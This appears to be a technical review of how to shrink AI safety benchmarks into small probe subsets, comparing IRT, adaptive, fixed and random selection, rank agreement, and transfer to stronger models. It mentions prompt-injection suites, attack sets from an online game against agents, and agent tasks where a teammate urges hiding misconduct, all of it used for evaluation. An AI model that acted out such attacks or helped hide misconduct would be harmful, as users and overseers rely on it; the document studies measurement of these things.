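Part of the mismatch probably comes from having few source models. With ten of 29 models held out, SafetyBench and WMDP had 19 source models each, while the other suites had 67 or 72. Nineteen models are very few for estimating the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 probes, so much of the apparent variation in discrimination could be noise.

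The results on SafetyBench fit this explanation. With 19 probes, the IRT methods reached about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. The adaptive test was still at 0.70 with 68 probes and reached only 0.82 with 3,000, while random subsets improved to 0.90 with about 556 probes and 0.97 with 3,000. Adding probes reduces the error of a random sample, but it doesn't correct a selection rule that keeps choosing the wrong ones. The version of the marginal rule that rotates through four difficulty bands did better than the adaptive test, reaching 0.84 with 68 probes, perhaps because the rotation makes it sample more widely.

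Redundancy also affects how many probes can be cut. If models that respond unsafely to one kind of prompt also tend to respond unsafely to others, a few probes of any kind will rank the models roughly correctly. AIR-Bench seems to be like this, since 38 random probes do so well despite covering at most 38 of its 314 categories. The six adaptive probes cover at most six categories. The other 308 or more are redundant for ranking these models, but the six probes don't directly test whether a model fails in any of them.

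HarmBench is the suite where only Anchor Points beat random selection. It is probably easy to compress because the models' failure rates on it are far apart, although Spagliardi and colleagues suggest the reason is that the models vary little on it. With nine random probes, a failure rate near 30% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, yet nine random HarmBench probes gave a rho of 0.88. That would be hard to explain if the failure rates were close together.

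On Anthropic Red Team, failure rates are close together, with 67 of the 77 models responding safely more than 95% of the time. A model that fails on 1% of the suite has about a 60% chance of passing every probe in a random subset of 51, and a model that fails on 2% has about a 35% chance. Many models therefore tie at zero failures. Choosing probes that the source models disagree on breaks some of these ties, which would explain why DISCO did as well as the adaptive test here.

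### Adaptive tests and fixed subsets compared

The best fixed subsets were almost as accurate as the adaptive test. The marginal information rule, which adds whichever probe most reduces the uncertainty about the source models, scored at most 0.05 below the adaptive test in the table. The gap closed with more probes. The marginal rule was slightly ahead at 38 probes on AIR-Bench (0.95 against 0.94), and the two were tied at 260 probes on Anthropic Red Team and 234 on WMDP.

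Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80 to 99.9% for the adaptive test and 80 to 99.8% for the marginal rule on four of the six benchmarks. The exceptions are HarmBench, where selection didn't help, and SafetyBench, where the adaptive test never reached 0.90. For most testers, the difference between the two methods is too small to justify giving every model a different set of probes.

The choice among fixed methods matters more. Anchor Points was the best method on HarmBench but no better than random on Anthropic Red Team. DISCO was among the best on Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests but the worst in the table on WMDP. The rule that adds up each probe's information over all the source models scored 0.68 on Anthropic Red Team, 0.10 below random. It probably chose probes that are informative mainly about the few less safe models, because a probe gives almost no information about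 a model that is nearly certain to pass it.

On WMDP, a random subset of 78 probes did at least as well as four of the five fixed methods. A tester who skips the random baseline could easily build an elaborate preset that is no better than random selection.

### What the latent score adds

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT's ability estimate, or latent score, can separate models whose ordinary safety scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models with safety scores above 95% have latent scores from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can have latent scores nearly five units apart.

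Most of that gap comes from the change of scale. IRT works in log-odds, where 95.7% becomes 3.1 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, a difference of 3.8. Stretching the scale adds no evidence about which model is safer, and it stretches the uncertainty too. With 1,000 identical probes with a discrimination of 1, the latent score would have a standard error of about 0.15 for a model with 43 failures and about 0.7 for a model with one.

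The latent score can, however, break ties between models that fail equally often. When every model answers the same probes, a model's latent score depends on its responses only through

Σ aⱼxⱼ

where aⱼ is the discrimination of probe j and xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A failure on a highly discriminating probe therefore costs more than a failure on a weak one. This makes sense if a single trait lies behind all the responses and the discriminations are accurate. Neither is certain on a suite that most models almost ace, since each discrimination then rests on a handful of failures. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves doubt that safety is one trait. A model may refuse direct harmful requests and still fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

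The two random baselines differ only in how they score the models, so comparing them separates the effect of the latent score from the effect of selection. The latent score usually made little difference. But on Anthropic Red Team with 260 probes, switching from plain safety scores to latent scores lowered rho from 0.96 to 0.91, and on WMDP with 78 probes it lowered rho from 0.86 to 0.80. These drops show that the latent score can change the order of models, but they don't prove that the new order is worse, because rho was measured against the ranking by plain safety score. A tester who uses the latent score needs a reason to prefer the new order.

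### What a rho of 0.9 permits

With ten models, a rho of 0.9 still leaves room for errors that could change a decision. Suppose a subset ranks the fourth-safest model first, pushing the top three down one place each. A company that used the subset to pick the safest model would pick the wrong one, but the squared rank differences, Σd², would add up to only 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and rho would be 1 − 72/990 = 0.93.

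| Error in a ranking of ten models | Σd² | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model moves three places and three others shift by one | 12 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Every model swaps with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) | 10 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Three models at each end are right and the middle four are in random order (average) | 10 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The last row is the most worrying in practice. A subset that carries no information about the middle four models can still get an average rho of 0.94, as long as the three safest and three least safe models are easy to place.

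Two studies of full suites suggest that the middle of a ranking is the least stable part. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares the rankings of 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. Google's Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, while models in the middle moved the most. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment that kept six models' responses fixed and reworded the judge's instructions in twelve ways. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, but those between them did.

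In that second experiment, rankings from two different wordings of the judge's instructions had an average tau of 0.89, so about one pair of models in 18 came out in opposite orders. Moving one model three places in a ranking of ten gives a rho of 0.93 and reverses one pair in 15. A subset with that rho can therefore disturb the ranking about as much as rewording the instructions does. This favours subsets, because few people would pay for the full suite to avoid an error about as large as one they already accept. The two errors can add up, though, and a test of a subset measures only the error from leaving out probes.

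Spagliardi and colleagues' figures are also averages over 70 to 100 random splits, so the results for some groups of ten models were worse than the average. Random splits made the task easier than it is in real use. Testers often want to compare new models with similar levels of vulnerability, but ten models drawn at random from 77 are likely to include some that are easy to rank.

### A second test with more models

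Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar test on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. They held out a quarter of the models in each of 20 random splits, which gives a steadier rho than ten models can. Their random baseline was also fairer, because the random subsets had the same number of probes from each benchmark as the chosen subsets, and they used the same regression to predict the full score from both.

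They built a fixed 25-probe test for each of the three traits they had found in the data. Refusal strictness is how readily a model refuses. Truthfulness covers mostly factual questions that invite false answers. Contextual harm is their name for whatever AdvBench and a set of health questions have in common.

| Trait | Error, chosen | Error, random | Rho, chosen | Rho, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
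| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the probes helped a lot with the ranking on truthfulness and hardly at all on contextual harm.

Adaptive tests did well when they were very short. About ten adaptively chosen probes predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random probes, and ranked the models with a rho of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 probes, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random subsets predicted scores at least as well as adaptive tests on five of the eight benchmarks. Random selection also caught up within a few dozen probes on AIR-Bench.

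On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive testing did not improve rankings, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it improved score predictions. These results could both hold, since a short adaptive test may well improve the estimated scores without improving the order. The results may also differ because the larger study had more than twice as many models for estimating how each probe behaves.

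Changing the ranking that the subset had to reproduce brought a larger improvement. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores tend to run opposite to those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels out much of the difference between models, and 25 adaptive probes recovered the resulting ranking with a rho of only 0.79. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, rho rose to 0.96. For all eight benchmarks together, the same reversal raised the rho of 25 random probes from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any selection method provided.

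The reversed average is easier to reproduce, but it isn't a better measure of safety. It gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. A tester who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones should probably report two rankings, each with its own subset.

Both studies split their models at random. In this one, 36 of the 192 models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, so most splits would have put closely related models on both sides. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the same probes will stay informative for future models.

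### Why rankings survive better than failure rates

Random subsets do so well on rankings partly because some of their error is the same for every model. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, work out how large this shared error is. If a subset happens to contain too many easy probes, all the models look safer than they are, and their order barely changes. The shared shift has a standard deviation of

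s = σ √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))) × √(r + (1 − r)/M)

for a subset of k probes from a suite of N and a group of M models. Here σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across probes, and r is the average correlation between two models' results.

If each model in a large group fails on 30% of a suite of 1,000 probes, and the correlation between models' results is 0.4, a random subset of 50 probes gives each model's estimated failure rate a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. The shift that all the models share has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Testing more models doesn't average this shift away, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same probes.

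For a preset, this is a permanent bias. If the designers happened to draw an easy subset, everyone who uses it will underestimate every model's failure rate, and the problem won't show up in the agreement between rankings. Ling and colleagues suggest drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. On 70 benchmarks of text, multimodal and agent tasks, this gave smaller errors on average than plain random sampling. Spagliardi and colleagues report only rank agreement, so a regulator can't tell from their results how far off the failure rates would be.

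### Attacks and agents

All six of Spagliardi and colleagues' benchmarks test a single response to a single prompt. Subsets would save more money when testing agents, systems in which a language model uses tools and acts over many steps, but there is less evidence about how well subsets work for agents.

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) selected 210 attacks from 194,331 different ones that players of an online game had written against ten imaginary agents. They reran the 10,935 successful attacks on seven models, kept the seven that worked best for each agent at each of three levels of defence, and used them to rank 34 models. Unlike the methods above, this one selects attacks for strength rather than for how well they separate models.

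The ranking changed little when Bazinska and colleagues kept three times as many attacks, or picked equal numbers from each of the models that players had attacked. Excluding the strongest attacks changed it more. They also had a language model rewrite the attacks for ten new agents, which gave a ranking with a rho of 0.75 with the original. Rewriting those attacks again for the original agents gave only 0.57. The rewritten attacks were weaker, so the researchers concluded that strong attacks matter more to the ranking than the particular agents do.

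The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than a test of 34 models would provide, because the comparison seems to have covered only seven. Bazinska and colleagues say that 90% of random rankings would score below 0.57. That is about right for seven models, but for 34 the figure would be well over 99%. Both 0.57 and 0.75 are also values that rho can take with seven models. With so few models, a rho of 0.57 could easily be chance.

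Researchers who develop attacks often need a subset for a different reason, which is to try an expensive method on a manageable number of targets. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes choosing 50 of 278 harmful behaviours from HarmBench by the similarity of their text. The rule picks the subset S that maximises

f(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ φ(i, j)

where φ(i, j) is the similarity between behaviour i in the full set and behaviour j in the subset. Each behaviour thus counts by how close it is to its nearest representative, and the subset also keeps the original proportions of each category. Like other rules that ignore earlier results, this one has no built-in bias towards common failures. For ranking a varied group of models it may be more trouble than it's worth, given how well 17 random HarmBench probes did.

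Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of a fixed subset on agents in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their benchmark has 240 tasks in which a model works in a team, and two of its eight parts concern safety. In one, a teammate pushes the model to take a dangerous shortcut, and in the other, a teammate asks it to help hide misconduct. The full evaluation runs each task five times, so they also made a "Lite" version with 40 tasks, five from each part. They chose each task by how well it helped reproduce its part's score.

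The Lite version ranked 25 model configurations in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94. But Wu and colleagues had chosen the tasks using those same configurations. When they chose the tasks using half of the configurations and tested on the other half, tau fell to 0.89. Random subsets with the same number of tasks from each part got 0.88. The average error in the score was 3.3 points for the chosen tasks and 3.5 for the random ones. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from taking a balanced sample rather than from choosing particular tasks.

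Wu and colleagues' results also show that shortening a mixed suite could remove many of its safety probes. At least 95% of the configurations passed each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those were among the 60 tasks in the two safety parts. Wu and colleagues list such tasks as candidates for replacement. If they had chosen 40 tasks only to reproduce the overall ranking, without requiring five from each part, many of the safety tasks would have been among the first removed.

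A subset that reproduces its own suite perfectly may still not predict the results of another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings of twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. With four rankings, that means an average Spearman's rho of about −0.2 between pairs, so there was no sign of agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which measures how far agents go along with harmful tasks, with scores of 0.04 and 0.06. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, both scored the maximum of 1.00. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since most of these results come from 50 samples per model, but noise alone is unlikely to produce such large reversals.

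This is a good reason for a tester on a fixed budget to run a few probes from each of several suites instead of one suite in full. In Spagliardi and colleagues' experiment, the adaptive test reached a rho of 0.90 on five suites with a total of 172 probes per model, 2% of the 8,467 in those suites. The tester would get five approximate rankings and, where they disagree, would have to decide which kind of unsafe behaviour matters most.

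## Results on capability leaderboards, with close pairs and stronger models

Both of the larger safety studies split their models at random, so most of their comparisons involved models that were easy to tell apart and that resembled the source models. Testers often face harder cases, such as two candidates with almost the same failure rate or a new model that does better than every source model. Researchers have examined both cases on capability benchmarks, because public leaderboards hold question-by-question results for hundreds of models.

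Much of this evidence should carry over to safety, because most selection methods use only a table of 0s and 1s, and the arithmetic of sampling is the same whether a 1 means a correct answer or a safe response. But safety data differ from capability data in three ways that may limit this. A judge has to label most safety responses and gets some of them wrong, whereas multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others, but models that refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too. Scores also vary widely on capability leaderboards, while nearly all models score close to the safe end on a suite like Anthropic Red Team.

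### How many probes it takes to order two models

Suppose model A fails on 10% of a large suite and model B on 12%, and a tester runs both on the same k randomly drawn probes. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, B's result minus A's on each probe is 1 when only B fails, −1 when only A fails, and 0 otherwise. Let δ be the gap between the failure rates (0.02 here) and d the share of probes on which exactly one model fails. Over the whole suite, these differences have mean δ and variance d − δ².

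The average difference over k random probes is roughly normal, with mean δ and standard deviation √((d − δ²)/k). The subset orders the models correctly when this average is positive, so

P(correct order) ≈ Φ(δ√k / √(d − δ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ reaches 0.8 at 0.84, and solving for k gives

k ≈ 0.71 (d − δ²) / δ²

If the two models' failures are independent, exactly one model fails on 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 19.6% of the probes, and k is about 346. If instead B alone fails on 3% of the probes and A alone on 1%, the failure rates are still 10% and 12%, but d is only 4% and about 70 probes are enough.

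Running both models on the same probes (pairing) makes the gap between their failure rates more precise, because the random choice of probes shifts both rates together and the shifts mostly cancel. With 70 probes, each model's failure rate has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is 2.4 points if the models disagree on 4% of probes, and 5.3 points if their failures are independent. Drawing a separate random subset for each model gives the 5.3-point error, however similar the models are.

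The number of probes needed depends heavily on both quantities:

| Gap in failure rates | Models disagree on 10% of probes | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 710 | 1,420 | 2,830 |
| 2 points | 180 | 350 | 710 |
| 5 points | 28 | 56 | 110 |

These figures are a little optimistic because they assume that the tester breaks ties with a coin toss. When d is 4%, seventy probes contain only 2.8 disagreements on average. An exact calculation shows that they put the pair in the right order 70% of the time, tie it 19% of the time and put it in the wrong order 11% of the time. Getting the right order 80% of the time, not counting ties, takes about 115 probes. The formula also assumes a very large suite. If the suite has only 1,000 probes, the requirements of 346 and 70 drop to about 257 and 66.

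Judge error has the opposite effect, and it has no close equivalent in capability benchmarks with an answer key. If the judge flips 2% of its labels at random, it creates disagreements between the models that are unrelated to how they behaved. In the example with 4% real disagreement, the observed disagreement rises to 7.6%, the gap shrinks slightly, and the tester needs about 145 probes instead of 70.

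The same arithmetic explains how a chosen subset can beat a random one. Of the 70 random probes, about 67 produce the same result for both models and contribute nothing to the comparison. If the tester could draw only from the 4% on which the models disagree, three probes would give the right order 84% of the time. But nobody knows in advance where two new models will disagree, so a selection method has to predict this from disagreements among the source models. The predictions become less reliable as the new models differ more from the source models.

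### The smallest gap a subset can detect

Yauney and colleagues measured how close two models can be before a subset stops ordering them reliably. They grouped pairs of target models by the gap in their full-benchmark accuracy, using bins of half a percentage point. For each bin, they computed how often the better model also scored strictly higher on the subset. The minimum detectable ability difference is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. For example, a subset with a value of 5 can reliably order models 5 points apart but not 2 points apart.

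They applied this measure to four multiple-choice or short-answer benchmarks, using leaderboard results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the others. In each of 50 trials they split both the questions and the models at random, chose subsets with up to 300 source models, and tested them on the rest. They compared four selection methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, with two kinds of random sampling.

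With ten questions, the best method could reliably order models only if they were at least 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The minimum gap was 3 points on MMLU, 6.5 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 6 on BIG-Bench Hard, although the paper's abstract gives 4 for BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU, ten random questions required a gap of at least 20 points, and tinyBenchmarks required 12.5.

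Choosing the questions rather than sampling them at random therefore makes a large difference when the subset is tiny. On the three larger benchmarks, the advantage had mostly disappeared by about 250 questions. At that size, random sampling was competitive and the detectable gap was about 2 points or less. On GPQA, random sampling matched the chosen subsets at 200 questions, nearly all of the 224 available in each trial.

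Anchor Points went from best to worst as the subsets grew. With 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters Anchor Points formed held a single question. The largest tenth held half of all the questions, so a few chosen questions had to represent very many others.

If two models each scored around 40% and their answers were independent, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 860 questions. In fact, 250 were enough, which suggests that leaderboard models with similar scores get many of the same questions right, as the pairing argument requires.

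The 250 figure doesn't transfer directly to safety suites, because disagreement depends on how often models fail. Two models that fail independently on 1% and 3% of probes disagree on only 3.9% of them, and about 70 probes would separate them. But a 2-point gap is large on a suite where most models fail less than 5% of the time. Separating failure rates of 1% and 2% would take about 210 probes, again if the failures are independent.

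Yauney and colleagues tested subsets on 32 similar models, all instruction-tuned with 8 billion parameters. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a gap smaller than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no further apart than that. A subset that small can't be relied on to order those pairs, though it won't necessarily reverse them. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could reliably detect only gaps of 2 points or more, which left the order of 21% of the pairs unreliable.

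With 25 questions, about two-thirds of the top model's comparisons exceeded the detectable gap, compared with one-third for a model in the middle of the ranking. A small subset may therefore identify a clear leader while ordering the middle models almost at random.

### Models stronger than the source models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a target model's full score from 50 questions. In the first test, they chose three-quarters of the models at random as source models and estimated the scores of the rest. In the second, the source models were the lowest-scoring half and the target models were the highest-scoring 30%. The second test is closer to the situation of a developer whose new model is better than all earlier ones.

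The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for six of the methods.

| Method, with 50 questions | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random subset, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, mixed estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
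| Random subset, weighted correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, nine of the ten alternatives to plain random sampling cut the error by more than 20% on average. Most of the benefit came from the regression and very little from the choice of questions, since searching through 10,000 subsets reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that plain random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their averages don't support this for similar models, since random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50.

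On stronger models, the regressions did far worse than a plain average. Adding questions hardly helped the regressions, because their error came from bias rather than chance. With 200 questions, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the regression on a random subset by 11.1.

A regression learns how each question's result relates to the full score among the source models. If every source model gets a question wrong, its result doesn't vary, so the question gets a weight of zero. But stronger models may differ on exactly those questions. Likewise, on a safety suite, a new model's predicted score would not change if it were the first to pass or fail a probe.

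### A correction that falls back on the plain average

The exception in the table is the weighted correction, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts from the plain average and adjusts it for the luck of the draw. In terms of failure rates, for a subset of k probes from a suite of N, the formula is

estimate = f + (1 − k/N)(u − r)

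Here f is the target model's actual failure rate on the probes the tester ran. A regression predicts the target's result on each probe from the source models' results on that probe. Its average prediction is r for the probes the tester ran and u for the rest.

For example, a tester runs 50 probes from a suite of 1,000 and the target fails on 30% of them. The regression predicts a failure rate of 26% on those 50 probes and 22% on the other 950, which suggests that the sampled probes are harder than the suite as a whole. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.95 × (22 − 26) = 26.2%.

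If the regression is useless and predicts the same rate for every probe, u equals r, so the estimate is the plain average. If its predictions are all 10 points too high, the error cancels. The correction needs a random subset, because otherwise the average prediction error on the probes that were run would not tend to match the error on the rest.

With stronger models, the correction beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average gain was only 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. The correction relies on the source models to predict where the target will fail, so it helps less as the target becomes less like them.

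### Whether the order survives

An error shared by all the models doesn't change their order, so these methods might still rank strong models well. Bowyer and colleagues checked rankings directly. In ordinary tests on 13 capability benchmarks, their combination of mRMR selection and kernel ridge regression generally had the smallest errors and the best rank correlations when there were at least 30 source models. They then repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and subsets of 10% of the questions.

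The table gives Spearman's rho. In the last two columns, all the target models come from the top 30%, and the source models come from the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%.

| Method | Similar models | Sources from bottom 70% | Sources from bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| tinyBenchmarks, mixed estimate | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
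| Anchor Points | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Random subset, plain average | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Random subset, weighted correction | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best method on similar models was one of the worst on stronger ones. The top 30% of models cover a narrower range of scores, which makes any ranking harder to reproduce. But the plain average on a random subset fell by only 0.01, so the narrower range can't be the main explanation. The weighted correction had the highest rho, but its lead over the plain average was within the margin of error.

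The winning method's score fell by 0.21 even in the easier version, where the source models ran right up to the target range. The method can therefore do worse when new models are only slightly stronger than earlier ones.

The regression probably contributes more to the collapse than the chosen questions do. Searching random subsets for the best regression gave nearly the same collapse as mRMR, while Anchor Points, which uses a weighted average, lost only 0.04. In ordinary tests, the regression also barely improved the ranking. On mRMR's questions, Bowyer and colleagues got a rho of 0.943 from a plain average and 0.944 from kernel ridge regression. A tester who wants only the order of the models can therefore skip the regression with little loss of accuracy, although the paper's tables for stronger models don't include results for the plain average on mRMR's questions.

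A subset's rankings suffer less when the models come from a new family than when they are stronger than the models used to choose the subset. In a further test, Bowyer and colleagues held out a model family, such as Meta's Llama or Google's models, and chose the subset without it. The rho for their method fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 and was still the highest. Questions that are hard for other models with similar scores evidently tend to be hard for models from an unfamiliar developer too.

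None of the safety results described so far include a comparable test. A safety suite also has to handle models at both extremes, because the next model may be much safer than the source models or, if someone has fine-tuned away its refusals, much less safe. Bowyer and colleagues noticed that their method overestimated the lowest scores and underestimated the highest, even among similar models. If the same happens with safety scores, the least safe models will look safer than they are.

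### Borrowing from other benchmarks

A tester can also use a model's results on one benchmark to predict its results on another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model, plus an overall level for each model and benchmark, were enough to predict a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 points.

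Zeng and Papailiopoulos then asked which ten benchmarks a tester should run to rank models on all the others. They counted only pairs of models at least five points apart. Ten benchmarks chosen freely put 88.9% of these pairs in the right order, and ten chosen from a list of benchmarks that are cheap to run put 86.2% in the right order. Both figures are probably too high for new models, because the researchers chose the benchmarks and measured the accuracy on the same data. Scores on the ten benchmarks already run also counted as exact.

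Accuracy depends heavily on the five-point margin. In a separate test with hidden scores, accuracy was 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart but 83.8% for all pairs. About 23% of the pairs were closer than five points, which implies that the method ordered only about 56% of those correctly, little better than chance. This estimate is rough because both accuracy figures are medians across benchmarks.

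Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested 27 models using only the scores of earlier models. The median error was 4.8 points after revealing five of the new model's scores and 2.6 after revealing ten. These results look more encouraging than those for stronger models, but they count the revealed scores as errors of zero. A typical model had 34 scores, so revealing ten made nearly a third of its errors zero by definition.

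A model's safety may be hard to infer from its capability scores, though the evidence here comes from only one safety suite. Across 133 benchmarks, the median correlation between a benchmark and its best predictor was 0.97. The safety suite had the lowest correlation, 0.62, and its best predictor was HumanEval, a programming test.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the models' answers as well as their scores. Its method places models that answer similar questions in similar ways close together, then predicts a model's score from its nearest neighbours. It works even if no two models have answered the same questions, a case where ordinary pairing is impossible.

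On 18 tasks, with one question per task, the method's average error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain score on that question. With eight questions per task, the plain score had a lower error than the method (9.2 points against 10.9), and a mixture of the two had an error of 7.3. Like the other methods, this one helps most when there are very few questions. An error of 7 points is still far too large to separate close models, unless much of the error is the same for both.

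### Why some studies find that small subsets work

The most favourable results come from EssenceBench, which Wang, Wang and colleagues tested on five capability benchmarks in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025). The method first removes questions that are nearly the same in wording or in how models score on them. It then runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best subsets found so far and keeps those that predict full scores most accurately.

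On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 500 questions chosen this way gave an error of 0.38 points, against 1.04 for a random subset. However, 500 questions is a large part of a benchmark with little more than a thousand. The ranking results are for HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions. With 400 questions, every model's predicted rank was within 5% of its true rank, measured as a share of all the models. With 200, every model was within 10%. With 50, the paper reports that 95% of models were within 10% in its results section, but within 5% in its abstract.

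These findings don't contradict Yauney and colleagues. On a leaderboard of 400 models, 5% is 20 places, so a subset could reverse almost every pair of neighbours and still pass that test easily. The EssenceBench test models also closely resembled the source models in score. The researchers removed low-scoring models, sorted the rest into ten bands by score, and took a tenth of each band for testing, so no test model could be much stronger than all the source models.

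A single rank correlation hides errors on close pairs in the same way. Suppose ten models have failure rates spaced 2 points apart, and a subset orders neighbours correctly 80% of the time. On average, it reverses 1.8 of the nine neighbouring pairs. Models at least 4 points apart are much easier to order, and if the amount of disagreement is about the same for every pair, the subset reverses only about 0.4 of the other 36 pairs. Kendall's tau therefore averages 0.90, even though the subset has a one in five chance of reversing any two neighbours.

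Adding very weak or very strong models to the comparison raises tau further but doesn't help the subset separate models with similar scores. In experiments by Yauney and colleagues, ten questions chosen by Anchor Points gave a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, but the detectable gap was 6 to 6.5 points on both. Tau was probably lower on GPQA because accuracy there ranged only from 21% to 45%, compared with 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, so far more pairs of models were close.

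A developer comparing many versions of one model during training can expect similarly favourable results if the source models cover the same range of scores and the versions differ by more than a few points. For a model that may fall outside that range, the plain average on a few hundred random probes is safer because its accuracy doesn't depend on the source models, although it was never the most accurate method on models similar to them.

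## What software testing found about reduced test suites

Rank correlations and score errors measure how closely a subset reproduces the full suite's results, but they don't show which failures it misses. Software engineers have counted such misses since the 1990s. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. In regression testing, developers rerun their tests after changing a program to find out whether the change broke anything. Test suites grow with the software and can become very slow. *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction* (Zhang, Marinov and colleagues, 2011) mentions a product whose full suite took nearly seven weeks to run.

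### Deleting, selecting and reordering tests

Yoo and Harman's *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* surveys the main ways to run fewer tests. Minimization, also called test-suite reduction, deletes tests that seem redundant. Selection picks the tests relevant to a particular change, usually those that run the modified code. Prioritization keeps every test but reorders them to find faults early.

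Developers normally use a minimized suite in place of the full one for many future versions, whereas with selection they choose tests again after every change. With prioritization, they put the tests in order and can stop whenever time runs out, so the first n tests form a subset of size n. This may not be the best subset of that size, because a single order has to suit every stopping point.

A preset of safety probes is most like a minimized suite, since testers choose it once and then run it on models built later. The main drawback of minimization is fault-detection loss, the share of faults, or of faulty versions, that the full suite catches and the reduced one misses.

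### How greedy reduction works

Minimization usually uses coverage to decide which tests are redundant. The tester lists requirements, such as running every function at least once, and keeps a set of tests that meets every requirement the full suite meets. Finding the smallest such set can take impractically long, so many tools use the same greedy method as EffiEval, but cover code instead of neurons. They repeatedly add the test that meets the most unmet requirements until the selected tests match the full suite's coverage.

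Suppose an online shop's program has six functions and five tests. The pattern is modelled on an example in Yoo and Harman's survey.

| Test | Function 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| t2 | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| t3 | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| t4 | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| t5 | | | | | ✓ | |

The greedy method starts with t1, which covers three functions. Each of the other tests would then add exactly one, so the method breaks the tie at random. It must take t2 to cover function 4, t4 to cover function 6, and either t3 or t5 to cover function 5, so it ends with four tests.

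Suppose function 5 divides the price of an order by its number of items. Test t3 calls it with three items, and t5 calls it with an empty order, which crashes the program. The two tests are interchangeable for function 5 under the coverage rule, so the greedy method has a 50% chance of keeping the one that finds the fault.

A better minimizer, the HGS method of Harrold, Gupta and Soffa, does worse here. It first picks every test that is the only one to cover some function, which gives t2 and t4. Functions 2 and 5 are still uncovered, and t3 covers both, so HGS adds it. The resulting suite of three tests is the smallest possible, but it always misses the crash.

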